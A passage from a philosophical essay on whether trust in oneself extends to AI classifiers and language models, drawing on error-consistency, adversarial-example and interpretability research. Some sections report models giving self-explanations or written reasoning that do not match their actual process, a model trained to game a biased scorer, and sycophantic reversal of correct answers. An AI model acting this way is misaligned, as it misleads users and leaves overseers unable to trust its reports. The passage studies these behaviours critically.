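| Expected agreement | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.06 |

The doctor shares ten of her twenty mistakes with her colleague but only five with the classifier, and she would share four by chance alone.

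The real figures were much like these. Geirhos and colleagues compared how people and sixteen standard image networks sorted pictures into sixteen categories, such as "car" and "dog". The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Some pictures were line drawings or silhouettes, and others combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. On these mixed pictures, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a widely used network. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711 with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates. The two networks tended to misclassify the same pictures, which were mostly not the ones that people misclassified.

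Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. Different mistakes are stronger evidence of different strategies than similar mistakes are of a shared one, because two systems with the same strategy should make similar mistakes, but systems with different strategies can make them too. The gap between networks and people also varied with the kind of picture. More accurate networks made mistakes more like people's on silhouettes, but not on line drawings.

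These networks are old now, and the measure has a flaw that matters more as machines improve. If the classifier reads 95 of 100 scans correctly, and the doctor misreads the same five plus fifteen others, their errors overlap as much as they can, yet kappa is only about 0.35. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) warns that a network more accurate than people can look less human for this reason alone. The paper also reanalyses a larger comparison of people with 52 networks on distorted photographs, adding margins of error. People still agreed with each other more than the networks agreed with them, but most of the differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise. The network whose errors were most like people's had learned from pictures paired with captions, which is a small sign that human language brings a machine's errors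 closer to ours.

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes the low human–machine figures partly to differences in accuracy. In its comparison, which used recordings from monkeys' brains, the average kappa was 0.13 between a network and a monkey and 0.22 between the monkeys. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.068 and 0.331.

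Today's models may also differ more from one another than the older networks did. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) had current models point at objects in pictures and measured how often a second attempt landed on the same wrong spot. GPT-6.1 repeated its own errors 83 per cent of the time, while a different model repeated them 39 per cent of the time. For Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 64 and 29 per cent. These results cannot be compared with the earlier ones, because they do not use kappa and compare models only with models, but they do show that different AI models often make different mistakes.

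### Mistakes in reasoning

Language models are closer to people, at least on everyday matters. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenes to complete. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. The right answer is "colder", since the soup isn't on the stove, but people and models both tend to get it wrong. Small changes in wording make a large difference. Of the people tested, 79 per cent answered correctly when the scene was about coffee, but fewer than one in a hundred did when it was about stew.

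People were right 71 per cent of the time. Across the 22 combinations of topic and question format, their accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the performance of the most humanlike model, Gemma-4-12b. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell in perfect step.) This was the best match out of 46, and agreement on single questions was only moderate. The match is unlikely to come from careless participants, because people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, and some defended their answer.

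The researchers then looked inside Gemma for a cause. They found some components that respond to the contents of a scene, such as whether it mentions a painting or a mountain, and others that respond to its structure, such as whether something is to the north or the south. Switching off the first group reduced the match with human answers much more than switching off the second. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns. They have direct evidence of this for the models, but for people they infer a shared mechanism from shared mistakes, a weaker inference that Geirhos and colleagues warned about.

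The top scorers, DeepSeek-R1 (90 per cent) and GPT-5.2 (87 per cent), also resembled people less, because they avoided mistakes that people make.

The evidence from unfamiliar puzzles is more mixed. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) used the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They had answers from over 1,700 people and ran two language models themselves, one at three levels of effort. For each wrong answer, a program searched for a small change to the correct rule that produces exactly that answer. In one puzzle, the rule was to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common wrong answer fits a rule that colours the rightmost shape red, which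 works for the first two examples but not the third.

The search explained about half of the wrong answers from people and about half of those from models. In these cases, both had adopted rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to tie the right operation to the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. A statistical test found no reliable difference between human errors and those of the two set-ups that outscored people.

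But people and models failed on different puzzles. The correlation between people's success rates and a model's was between 0.30 and 0.34, while the correlation between pairs of model set-ups was between 0.49 and 0.82. Some of the agreement between set-ups is unsurprising, because three of the four were the same model. The search could explain only errors close to the correct rule. If people and machines also make mistakes that are further from the rule and quite different in kind, these would mostly be in the half of the errors that the search did not explain.

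The two studies are compatible. Human writing is full of everyday scenes about soup and stoves, so a model trained on it might well pick up human slips along with human knowledge. The puzzles, however, are designed to be new. On these, a shared tendency to settle for a good-enough rule could lead humans and models to make the same types of mistake, but not in the same places.

### Adversarial examples and strange intelligence

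People can deliberately search for a machine's mistakes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a system get it wrong. With an image classifier, an attacker can calculate which way to nudge each pixel to raise the score for the wrong label, and many tiny nudges add up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2014 made pictures that consistently misled classifiers but looked the same as the originals to people. The doctor might see no difference between two such scans, while the classifier labelled one a scar and the other a tumour.

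Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took such cases to show that the networks had not learned the concepts behind their labels. They compared the networks to a Potemkin village, a false front that is convincing only from the road. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that the altered pictures differ from the originals in ways the networks can detect, and that the networks respond consistently to these features, which humans cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Ilyas. They think the misled classifier is responding reasonably by an alien method, and they point out that we don't deny that people are intelligent just because optical illusions fool them.

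Whether the features are a superficial shortcut or a real regularity hardly matters to the question of whether faculties differ in kind. Either way, the classifier uses features that people do not, which is strong evidence that it differs from people in the information it uses and not merely in skill.

Adversarial examples are one case of what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence, which combines abilities and inabilities in a pattern not found in people. A strange intelligence may be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another. Even within one domain, it may combine great insight with blunders few humans would make, like mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They take intelligence to be the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and there are so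 many possible goals and environments that any overall score depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. A test that predicts a broad range of abilities in people, such as an IQ test, may therefore predict very little in a machine.

Their argument is mostly a priori. They expect strange patterns because the architecture, history and goals of AI systems are unlike ours, and they illustrate this with examples instead of measuring it. Some of the examples also become less accurate as AI systems improve. They say that AI systems struggle to interpret everyday visual scenes reliably, which is less true of the newest vision-language models than of earlier ones. This doesn't refute the general prediction, because a system can lose one blind spot and keep or gain others. How well the prediction fits today's models depends on the task, and on soup and stoves at least, one of them made much the same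 mistakes as people do.

### Internal representations

A neural network converts a picture or a sentence into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. Similar inputs tend to get similar lists. To compare two networks, researchers can give both the same thousand pictures and check whether each picture has the same nearest neighbours in both. If it does, the pictures closest to a certain spaniel in one network are also closest to it in the other. Researchers can also compare the whole layout, including how far the spaniel is from a lorry.

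In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even when one has learned from pictures and another from text, because all of them are approaching a single statistical model of the world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if brains share that statistical model, larger and more broadly trained models should also match brain recordings better. AI systems and humans would then develop similar representations however much their inputs and learning differed, which would support the hope that AI faculties resemble ours.

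*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that models converge, with each other and even with the human brain, "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what they converge to. Others doubt the measurements. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) tested whether bigger models get higher similarity scores just because they are bigger. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they calculated what scores unrelated representations would get by chance and corrected for that. After the correction, bigger models still agreed more on which items are close to each other, but the increase in similarity of the overall layout largely disappeared.

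Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, have since shown that the correction can remove such a trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers, so it remains open whether whole layouts converge. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one standard measure of the whole layout, untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to each other, while trained models scored 0.612. At least part of the likeness therefore comes from the networks' shared design and not from anything they have learned about the world. The likeness was concentrated in the stages where models take in a question, and it was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

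*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that two sets of numbers can correlate without representing the same thing. Showing that they represent the same thing would require looking at how each system uses its representations. This seems right, and the adversarial examples illustrate it. A doctor and a classifier may both group tumours together while relying on different signs of a tumour.

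### A workspace for thoughts

Research at the AI company Anthropic has directly studied how a model uses information. It starts from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain does most of its work in specialised circuits without awareness, and that a small part of the information enters a shared "workspace", where it becomes available for speech, memory and deliberate reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

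The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that make the model more likely to produce a particular word, either at once or later. For each stage of processing, they estimated how a small change in activity would affect the chances of every word, and averaged the results over a thousand varied texts. Averaging picks out patterns that make the model ready to mention a concept in general, and drops those that led to a word only in one context. They call the resulting patterns the J-space, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any stage.

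The search selected these patterns only for preparing words, but they turned out to carry silent reasoning as well. When researchers told the model to compute 3² − 2 while writing out an unrelated sentence, "9" and then "7" appeared in the J-space. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked about the language, and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello and "Franc" as the old currency. Yet when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Anthropic reports that Claude still conversed normally with the whole J-space blocked, but lost its higher-order abilities.

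The model resembles the human mind in dividing fluent routine work from slower work with reportable contents, and nobody designed this division into it. The resemblance is in function, however, and Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, list differences in structure. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, while a language model passes information through its stages in one direction for each word, although the words it has already written feed back into it. The brain probably has dedicated cells for its workspace, while the model uses the same units for everything. The J-space also seemed to hold about 25 concepts at once, compared with three or four items in human working memory, but many of the 25 overlapped, and a later analysis put the number of distinct ideas at around six.

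This evidence calls for some caution because Anthropic was studying its own model, and the commentators were judging a result that extends their own theory, which not all neuroscientists accept. Still, the swaps of Spanish for French are interventions with clear effects, which are harder to explain away than a correlation.

### Do the stated reasons match the process?

Unlike the classifier, the language model outputs reasons, and the reader would like to know whether the shift in the meaning of "harm" actually caused it to reject his argument.

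A model's account of its own reasoning may not be accurate. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by the same group in which a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. For example, a model might describe carrying the one, because that is how people explain addition, even though it calculated the sum quite differently.

People also make up explanations for their own choices. In experiments on choice blindness, someone picks one of two photographs and the experimenter secretly hands him the other. He often fails to notice and explains why he preferred the one he didn't choose. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that people and AI systems have similar limits in reporting on their own thinking. People can report fairly well on slow, step-by-step thinking, but they make up stories about the fast, automatic kind. Dehaene and Naccache add that there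 is not yet enough evidence for the same split in the J-space.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Since each new word depends on those already written, this text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation given afterwards. But it can also leave out things that influence the answer, so someone who reads only the text can miss them. When researchers gave Claude fabricated search results, "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space even when the output mentioned no suspicion. In a model that its developers had deliberately trained to please a biased scoring system, "reward" and "bias" appeared internally.

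There is also evidence that what a model can report is connected to how it reasons. The French swap changed both the model's report and its further inferences. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted. Removing the patterns that this training had put into the J-space largely undid the improvement. So the reasons a language model gives are sometimes the ones that shaped what it did and sometimes not, as with people. Models are harder to judge, though, because readers have a lifetime's practice in guessing when a person is rationalising and little practice with models.

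### Is the human yardstick fair?

All these comparisons use humans as the standard, which some philosophers think makes the comparisons biased. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call it anthropocentric to define general intelligence by what humans happen to do well. Humans learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic, and an intelligent dolphin could design a test that we would do badly on. Studdiford and Lupyan object to a double standard in which people say a machine that stumbles over a question's wording is "not really reasoning" but attribute the same mistake in a person to a lapse of attention.

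These are good objections to using likeness to us as a measure of merit. They have less force when the question is likeness itself, since we can't tell whether a system is similar to us without comparing it with us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and they chose the words "familiar" and "strange" to make the human point of view explicit. They also ask who "we" are, because people differ too. The kappa between two people looking at the same pictures is 0.331, well below the 1 that would mean perfect agreement, and a machine would only have to match the human figure to count as one of us.

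Test conditions can also mislead. The psychologist Chaz Firestone distinguishes a system's performance on a given occasion from its competence, meaning what it is able to do. One of the models that LeGris and colleagues tested solved 25 per cent of the puzzles at low effort and 72 per cent at high effort with the same weights, so the low score was a poor measure of what it had learned. The people in the picture experiments had a fifth of a second per picture, and they might also have done better with more time.

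Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, finds a similar bias in the vocabulary of epistemology, where "testimony" usually requires a speaker who intends to communicate. Bell would keep the human concepts but treat an AI as if it were a human informant only for a particular question, while tracking where the comparison holds and where it fails. This is sensible advice for experiments too, because whether a machine is similar enough to us depends on what we want to infer from the similarity.

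### Game engines, classifiers and language models

A game engine trained by self-play starts from the same information as its human opponent, the position on the board. But its training and search differ in kind from a player's learning and thinking, and it doesn't give reasons for its moves.

The classifier also differs in kind from the doctor, mainly because it makes different mistakes and is sensitive to features she can't see. The size of the difference is less certain than the 2020 figures suggested, since part of the gap came from unequal accuracy. But if the classifier's labels came from other doctors, it may well share some of her mistakes.

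The faculties of language models are partly like ours, and how much they differ depends on the aspect compared and the subject. The models' inputs and way of learning are unlike ours, but the content they learn is largely human. They share many everyday errors with people, and on new puzzles they share types of error more than particular failures. Their internal division of labour resembles ours more in function than in construction. As they become more accurate, they stop making some of the mistakes that made them seem human.

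None of this shows how similarly the reader and his model think about promises to the dead. A model can learn from a great deal of human writing on promises, which is some reason to expect them to think alike. But calculating their error consistency requires knowing which answers were errors.

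## Does the argument from self-trust reach AI systems?

In the argument from self-trust, only steps 2 and 3 concern the source that a person is deciding whether to trust. Step 1 is about the person herself, and steps 4 and 5 follow from the earlier steps. So the argument applies to the doctor's classifier or the reader's language model only if step 2, about upbringing, or step 3, the shared-faculty premise, is true of it.

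Philosophers have written very little about extending the argument from self-trust to AI, and there may be no paper yet that works through its steps for a machine. The nearest work addresses other questions. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* examines the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a new problem. In a booklet of talks from UC Irvine (2026), Annalisa Coliva argues that "hinge trust" explains how trust in AI is possible at all. The idea is inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared the things people take for granted in any inquiry to the hinges on which a door turns. Coliva may be right, but people can also trust horoscopes, so explaining how trust is possible does not give them a reason to trust, as the argument from self-trust was supposed to do.

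### How alike is alike enough?

Fricker's principles BP1 and BP2 let a person who believes she is reliable extend trust to others who resemble her in whatever makes her reliable. Whom she can trust on this basis depends heavily on how specifically she describes the resemblance.

Suppose the doctor describes her faculties in detail. She has human eyes, memories of particular patients, and a way of reasoning that she shares with her colleagues. The classifier has a grid of brightness values and a set of weights, and the language model has numbered pieces of text. On this description, the shared-faculty premise is false of both AI systems.

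Suppose instead she says only that she has reliable faculties. The classifier may well have those too, but she can't know that until she has investigated it. Once she has, she can trust it because of what she found, and she doesn't need the comparison with herself. Fricker raises this problem about trust in other people, where it is less serious because many descriptions fall between the two extremes and fit nearly every person. It is much harder to find one that fits a machine.

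Such a description would have to pick out a feature that explains why the doctor is reliable. Fricker says that, strictly, a lawlike correlation would do, but she doubts that anyone could establish one firmly enough without a causal explanation. People must also be able to find out whether the machine has the feature. Bell adds a condition adapted from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, that there must be no known difference between the person and the machine that would stop the feature from having the same effect in both.

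The word "known" makes Bell's condition easier to meet the less one knows about the machine. This may do little harm when the question is about a system's role, such as how to choose between two AI advisers. Bell thinks treating an AI like a human informant works best for such questions, and probably not for questions that depend on how the system works inside. The shared-faculty premise is about how the system works inside. However, a few philosophers argue that language models have states somewhat like beliefs, and Bell allows that the comparison could extend to more questions if they are right.

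### Candidates in between

The doctor is reliable partly because she revises her opinions when she meets evidence against them. She used to call too many shadows scars, but biopsies showed her the mistakes, and now she does it less. Being willing to revise helps people only if they find out about their mistakes, so it explains less in the case of the reader and his argument about promises, because nothing ever showed him he was wrong about the dead.

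AI systems differ a lot in whether and how they revise their judgments. A classifier in use does not revise, and will normally give the same scan the same score unless engineers retrain it. A game engine revises its estimate of a move as it searches further ahead. A language model often changes its answer when a user objects, but the change usually lasts only for that conversation, and the model may accept bad objections as readily as good ones. Bell mentions sycophancy, the tendency of these models to tell users what they want to hear, as relevant to whether anyone should rely on their output.

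In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right. A user objects to every answer, with good objections to the 30 wrong ones and bad objections to the 70 right ones. The model reverses 27 of the wrong answers and 56 of the right ones. It ends up with only 41 right answers, though anyone who saw just the 27 corrections would think it was open to evidence. To find out whether a model responds to evidence or just to opposition, a user has to try some objections he knows are bad, which he can do only where he already knows the answer.

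Calibration is another possible explanation of a person's reliability. A person is well calibrated if her confidence matches her success, so that about 80 per cent of the things she is 80 per cent sure of are true. But calibration can't explain why she is right as often as she is, because it only describes how often she is right at each level of confidence. A calibrated source may also be useless. If half the shadows in a collection of scans are tumours, a program that gives every shadow a 50 per cent chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor identify the tumours. Perhaps her reliability is explained by the habit that keeps her calibrated, such as asking herself how she might be wrong. If so, she should look for that habit in the machine, and a percentage printed next to an answer is poor evidence of it.

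Sharing concepts with a model gives a reader little reason to trust its judgment on hard cases. The two must mean roughly the same thing by "promise" or "harm" to disagree about it, and having a concept does bring some reliability in applying it. Someone who called teapots promises would not have the concept of a promise. But this reliability covers only clear cases, which nobody needs to ask about. Two philosophers who disagree about promises to the dead both know what a promise is, and at least one of them is wrong. The doctor's patient knows what a tumour is and still can't read the scan. It is also hard to establish that a machine has the same concept as a person, because a classifier can sort most scans as the doctor would while responding to features she can't see.

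The best candidate for a relevant similarity between the doctor and the classifier is probably a history of correction. The doctor is good at reading shadows because she has read thousands of them and learned from later biopsies which ones she had misread. If the classifier's labels came from biopsies, it has a similar history. This similarity is not trivial. It helps explain why the doctor is reliable, and engineers can confirm it from their records without first measuring how often the classifier is right. BP2 therefore seems to apply to a machine in this case.

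This gives only limited support for trusting the classifier, though. Correction helps only a learner that picks up the right patterns, and Fricker notes that reliability is always relative to an environment. The doctor's eyes are reliable in a lit room but not in fog. The classifier's history of correction does not show whether scans from a new make of scanner are similar enough to the ones it learned from for it to classify them reliably.

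The comparison with the doctor is also unnecessary. A hospital manager who has never read a scan could reason the same way from the general fact that practice with feedback tends to make learners better. Fricker's patient does something similar when she trusts her doctor because of the medical school he went to. The manager relies on his own mind to weigh the evidence, as everyone must, but he trusts the classifier because of that evidence.

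A system that is more like a person does not necessarily have a better history of correction. The self-play engine has the cleanest history, since the rules settle who won every game, yet it is in most ways the least like us. The language model is more like us, but nothing comparable has ever corrected its judgments about promises to the dead.

Zagzebski's version of the argument requires more than similar faculties. In a passage that Fricker quotes, Zagzebski describes the people she is committed to trusting as having "the same natural desire for truth" and the same general powers as she has. A classifier or a language model probably doesn't desire anything. The closest substitute is the score it was trained to maximize, and a score based on raters' approval, unlike one based on biopsies, can reward something other than the truth. Anyone using the score as a stand-in for the desire would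 first have to find out what it measured, so they would again be trusting the system because of what they had learned about it.

### Who influenced whom

Step 2 requires only that others shaped a person's opinions, not that they resemble him. But the influence between people and language models has mostly run from people to the models, which learned from text that people wrote. The reader got his views about promises from his parents, his friends and some books, so he could be an excellent judge of promises even if every language model were hopeless.

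Foley's reasoning can still support an inference from the model to people. If the model is reliable, then the people who wrote its training text were probably reliable too. This gives someone who already trusts the model a reason to trust people, but it gives no one a reason to trust the model. That would require inferring the model's reliability from the reliability of its sources, which is a weaker inference because a model can learn badly from good sources.

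Perhaps the model is more like the reader's fellow pupil. Fricker finds two claims in Foley's idea of a shared upbringing, that people come under the same influences and that they end up with many of the same beliefs. Both are partly true of the reader and the model, which was trained on many of the books the reader grew up with. But the model was trained on forum posts by people with a poor grasp of chemistry as well as on chemistry textbooks, and by a method that no school uses.

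A model that learns to predict text learns to match what people write, whether or not it is true. If seven in ten of the texts that mention a certain bridge give the wrong date for it, a model trained only to predict such texts, and which picks answers in proportion to how often they appear, will give the wrong date about seven times in ten. The second stage of training may correct this error if the people scoring the answers know the date, but it may introduce a new one if they prefer a more pleasing answer. Some mistakes aren't copied from people, as when a model cites a nonexistent book because the title resembles those of real books. So the reader can't assume that the model has inherited human competence intact, or that all its faults will be human ones.

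A self-play engine gets its rules and design from people but none of their opinions about which moves are good, so it can't pick up a bad opening from a popular book. Step 2 therefore gives a chess player no reason to trust the engine, even though she may be able to learn more about chess from it than from anyone alive.

Chess players now study with engines, and something similar is happening with language models on a much larger scale. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as actively shaping what people collectively know. The models select the information people receive, often in place of a web search, and people go to them for personal and highly specialised advice. Suppose a girl grows up putting most of her questions to a chatbot. By twenty, she may have taken so many opinions from it, directly or through teachers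 who used it, that she could be reliable only if the chatbot had been, which would make step 2 true for her.

It would still give her less than it gives Foley. The chatbot that shaped her is the one from her childhood, and its makers have probably replaced it many times since. She would need a further reason to think the current version is as good.

A more serious problem is that she can remove the inconsistency in two ways. If she trusts the opinions she got from the chatbot but not the chatbot itself, she can start trusting it or stop trusting those opinions. Most people could not stop trusting the opinions they got from other people, because they would have hardly any left to reason with. But she could stop trusting the chatbot's opinions if it had taught her only history and law, say, and she had other ways of learning about them. Fricker complains that Foley doesn't worry enough about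 this possibility, that people who reflect on how they form their beliefs may come to doubt them. As the chatbot provided more of her education, she would find it harder to stop trusting the opinions she got from it, and would come under more pressure to trust it even though it had not become more accurate.

The influence could also be circular, since developers now train models partly on text that people wrote with the help of earlier models. A user and her chatbot might then agree about a battle only because both accounts came from the same older chatbot.

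### If the premise fails

Step 2 is mostly false of AI systems for now. Step 3 is false of them if the description is detailed and useless if it is empty. Where a description in between fits, the support for trust comes from the evidence about the system. It does not follow that people should distrust AI, because the argument says only that a source deserves some trust if it is similar to oneself. This leaves open whether a dissimilar source deserves trust too.

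Foley uses the example of bats, which find moths in the dark by listening to echoes. Hardly any human can do this. Anyone who has watched bats feed would be wise to believe that there is a moth where a bat suddenly turns, even though bats are too unlike us for similarity to be a reason to trust them.

Having no reason to trust a source is different from having a reason to distrust it. In the ferry example, a stranger's opinion moved the woman with the list from 50 per cent to 60. If she knew nothing about the source and could infer nothing about it from self-trust, she would stay at 50. If she distrusted the source in the strict sense, she would drop below 50, so hearing "no ferry" would make her expect one. That would make sense only if the source were wrong more often than right, and she would need evidence for this, just as she would need evidence that it was right more often than wrong.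 Nobody who finds the classifier alien thinks that the label "probable tumour" is evidence of a scar.

A sceptic may claim only that a source with nothing known in its favour is probably no better than a guess. That is sensible for a machine found in a field, because there are many more ways to produce false answers than true ones, and a guess at a question with a hundred possible answers is nearly always wrong. But this doubt rests on a lack of information about the machine, so it would apply equally to a machine that resembled the sceptic. It applies to few AI systems in use, because somebody usually knows how developers trained them and how well they have performed so far.

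Zagzebski allows some reliance on sources that don't share our faculties. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, she counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. On her account, a person is justified in treating a source as an authority if they conscientiously judge that following it is more likely to give them beliefs that survive their own reflection than working things out for themselves. Zagzebski models this condition on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A thermometer can meet the condition without having anything like a human faculty, but the person still needs grounds other than similarity to themselves for judging that it does.

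Unlikeness does make AI systems harder to judge, because some of the many shortcuts people use to judge each other depend on likeness. If a tenant's neighbour correctly explains the most difficult clause in her lease, she will assume that he can also read the date on it. That assumption is safe with people, since hardly anyone can do the first and not the second, but it may not be safe with a system that combines great ability with odd failures. This may be partly why chatbots are as hard to judge as Magnus says they are. A tenant who relies on such a system has lost one way of telling how far to trust it, but she doesn't yet have any reason to think that the date is wrong.

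### Foley's intentions and the charge of prejudice

Foley was writing about people, so his argument is not refuted if it fails to extend to machines. He already allowed that it might not cover creatures with very different minds, and an AI system that fails steps 2 and 3 is a similar case. Still, those steps require influence and similar cognitive equipment, which need not be human, so it makes sense to ask whether a machine could ever qualify.

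Foley's argument depends on what people believe about a source, so a user who is convinced that his chatbot thinks just as he does would be inconsistent if he gave it no trust at all. He would do better to re-examine that conviction, because a system that learned from human writing will sound human whether or not it reasons as people do.

The opposite complaint is that anyone who presumes that strangers, but not machines, can be trusted is simply favouring her own kind. Bell discusses an argument by Amber Ross that lends this some support. Ross points out that patients defer, often justifiably, to experts whose reasoning they could neither carry out nor assess. Yet many people say that doctors and judges should not act on an AI's output unless somebody can explain how the system reached it. Ross then asks whether the features that make experts trustworthy are essentially human. If they are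 not, a machine could have them too.

Ross's question is a fair test, but someone can pass it and still refuse to extend the argument from self-trust to AI systems. The doctor doesn't treat her trust in herself as a reason to trust the classifier, because it lacks most of what explains her skill. She refuses to take her patient's opinion of the scan for the same reason, although he is as human as she is. Similarly, the cook with two scales from one production line can decline to extend his trust to an untested scale from an unknown maker without being prejudiced against the maker.

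But the complaint does succeed against a universalist who trusts people without evidence while demanding it of machines. Take again the question of which laptop is the best value on a small budget. Fricker argues that ordinary human faculties don't explain why anyone is right about this. If the universalist still gives a stranger some trust on the question, he can't refuse it to a language model trained on thousands of laptop reviews on the ground that the model has no eyes, because eyes aren't what makes people good at choosing laptops. He could require evidence from both, as Fricker does, but then the argument from self-trust would justify little trust even in other people. Or he could give both a little trust without evidence, but he would need a reason that doesn't depend on their being like him.

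## Does an intelligible answer deserve the benefit of the doubt?

Tyler Burge gives a reason to place some trust in any rational speaker. Suppose a tenant reads on a screen that her landlord must give a month's notice before raising the rent. She understands the sentence, which is presented as true, but knows nothing else about its source. Burge thinks she is entitled to believe it.

### From an intelligible message to a true one

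In a 1993 paper called "Content Preservation", Burge defended what he calls the Acceptance Principle. A person is entitled to accept something that she understands and that is presented to her as true, unless she has stronger reasons not to. To be entitled, in his sense, she needn't be able to say why she may believe it. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument behind the principle:

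1. An intelligible message is a sign of a rational source, because putting a claim into words takes beliefs, intentions and some ability to use reasons.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth, because it tends to form true beliefs, to correct false ones, and to say what it believes.
3. So an intelligible message is a sign of truth.

Other information can cancel any of these signs. But the argument does not require the source to resemble the hearer. Graham says the source could be a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob.

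The claim about sincerity looks doubtful, since rational people lie when it suits them. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of anyone's interests. A liar may be serving his own ends rationally, but he is also working against this function. A hearer can presume that the speaker's reason is working as it should unless she has grounds to suspect that special interests are influencing him.

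Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle but doubts that Burge has shown it to follow from the nature of reason. He argues that things often fail at their functions. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, and a rabbit may flee more often when there is no danger than when there is. He also points out that much of what people tell each other comes from what they have seen, and Burge no longer holds that perception must be reliable, even in normal conditions. Graham's most damaging objection is that reason's function may be to give a person the truth, and not also to pass it on to others. Saying something is an action, so someone who weighs her reasons and lies to prevent a great harm need not be irrational in any respect, any more than someone who chooses a nap over a walk.

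The philosopher Jennifer Lackey tests the principle on a source quite unlike us. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* retells her case, an extraterrestrial drops what looks like a diary in English about events on its home planet, and a man finds it. Lackey thinks he would be gullible to believe it, because he has no reason to think that it really is English or that it isn't ironic. Some philosophers don't share her intuition. Christopher Green answers with a parallel case, in which a woman finds herself in an unfamiliar place and seems to see objects through a window, though for all she knows the window is a television screen. Green asks why the man may not believe the diary if the woman may still believe her eyes.

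Green's parallel holds for people who know nothing about their source, but the tenant usually knows that she is using a chatbot and roughly how chatbots come to write English. Burge himself wonders, admitting some hyperbole, whether his principle could ever settle the matter for anyone over eleven.

### The four colour theorem

Burge applied his view to a computer proof of the four colour theorem in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). The theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken verified it in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 graphs, which are networks of points and lines. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Thomas Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem only empirically, because they have to rely on a claim about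 how machines behave, namely that carefully written programs reliably produce true outputs. Burge held that the program's output gives an a priori warrant, meaning one whose force comes from reason and understanding rather than experience. Strictly, the warrant covers only the program's result about the 1,834 graphs.

In a summary that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Burge says that intelligible claims come backed by "a rational source or resource of reason". Appel and Haken's program from the 1970s has no beliefs or intentions, so it is hard to see how it could be a rational source. But it can count as a resource of reason, because people who understood the problem wrote its instructions, and its output carries their reasoning much as a page of working would.

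Burge later gave up part of this position. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that by 2011 Burge thought the warrant people get from others' words was always empirical. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, his reason was that a hearer must first perceive the words. This presumably brings him closer to Tymoczko about the theorem, since a mathematician has to read the screen. But he kept the Acceptance Principle, under which the mathematician still doesn't need evidence that programs are reliable before she believes the output.

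### Where a language model breaks the argument

Nobody wrote the steps a language model follows to answer a question about rent. The model counts as a resource of reason only if it preserves the reasoning of the people whose writing it learned from. Memory is conditionally reliable, in a sense Graham takes from Alvin Goldman, because what comes out is mostly true if what went in was mostly true. Appel and Haken's program is also conditionally reliable, to a high degree. A language model is less so, because it can learn from accurate books and then cite a book that does not exist.

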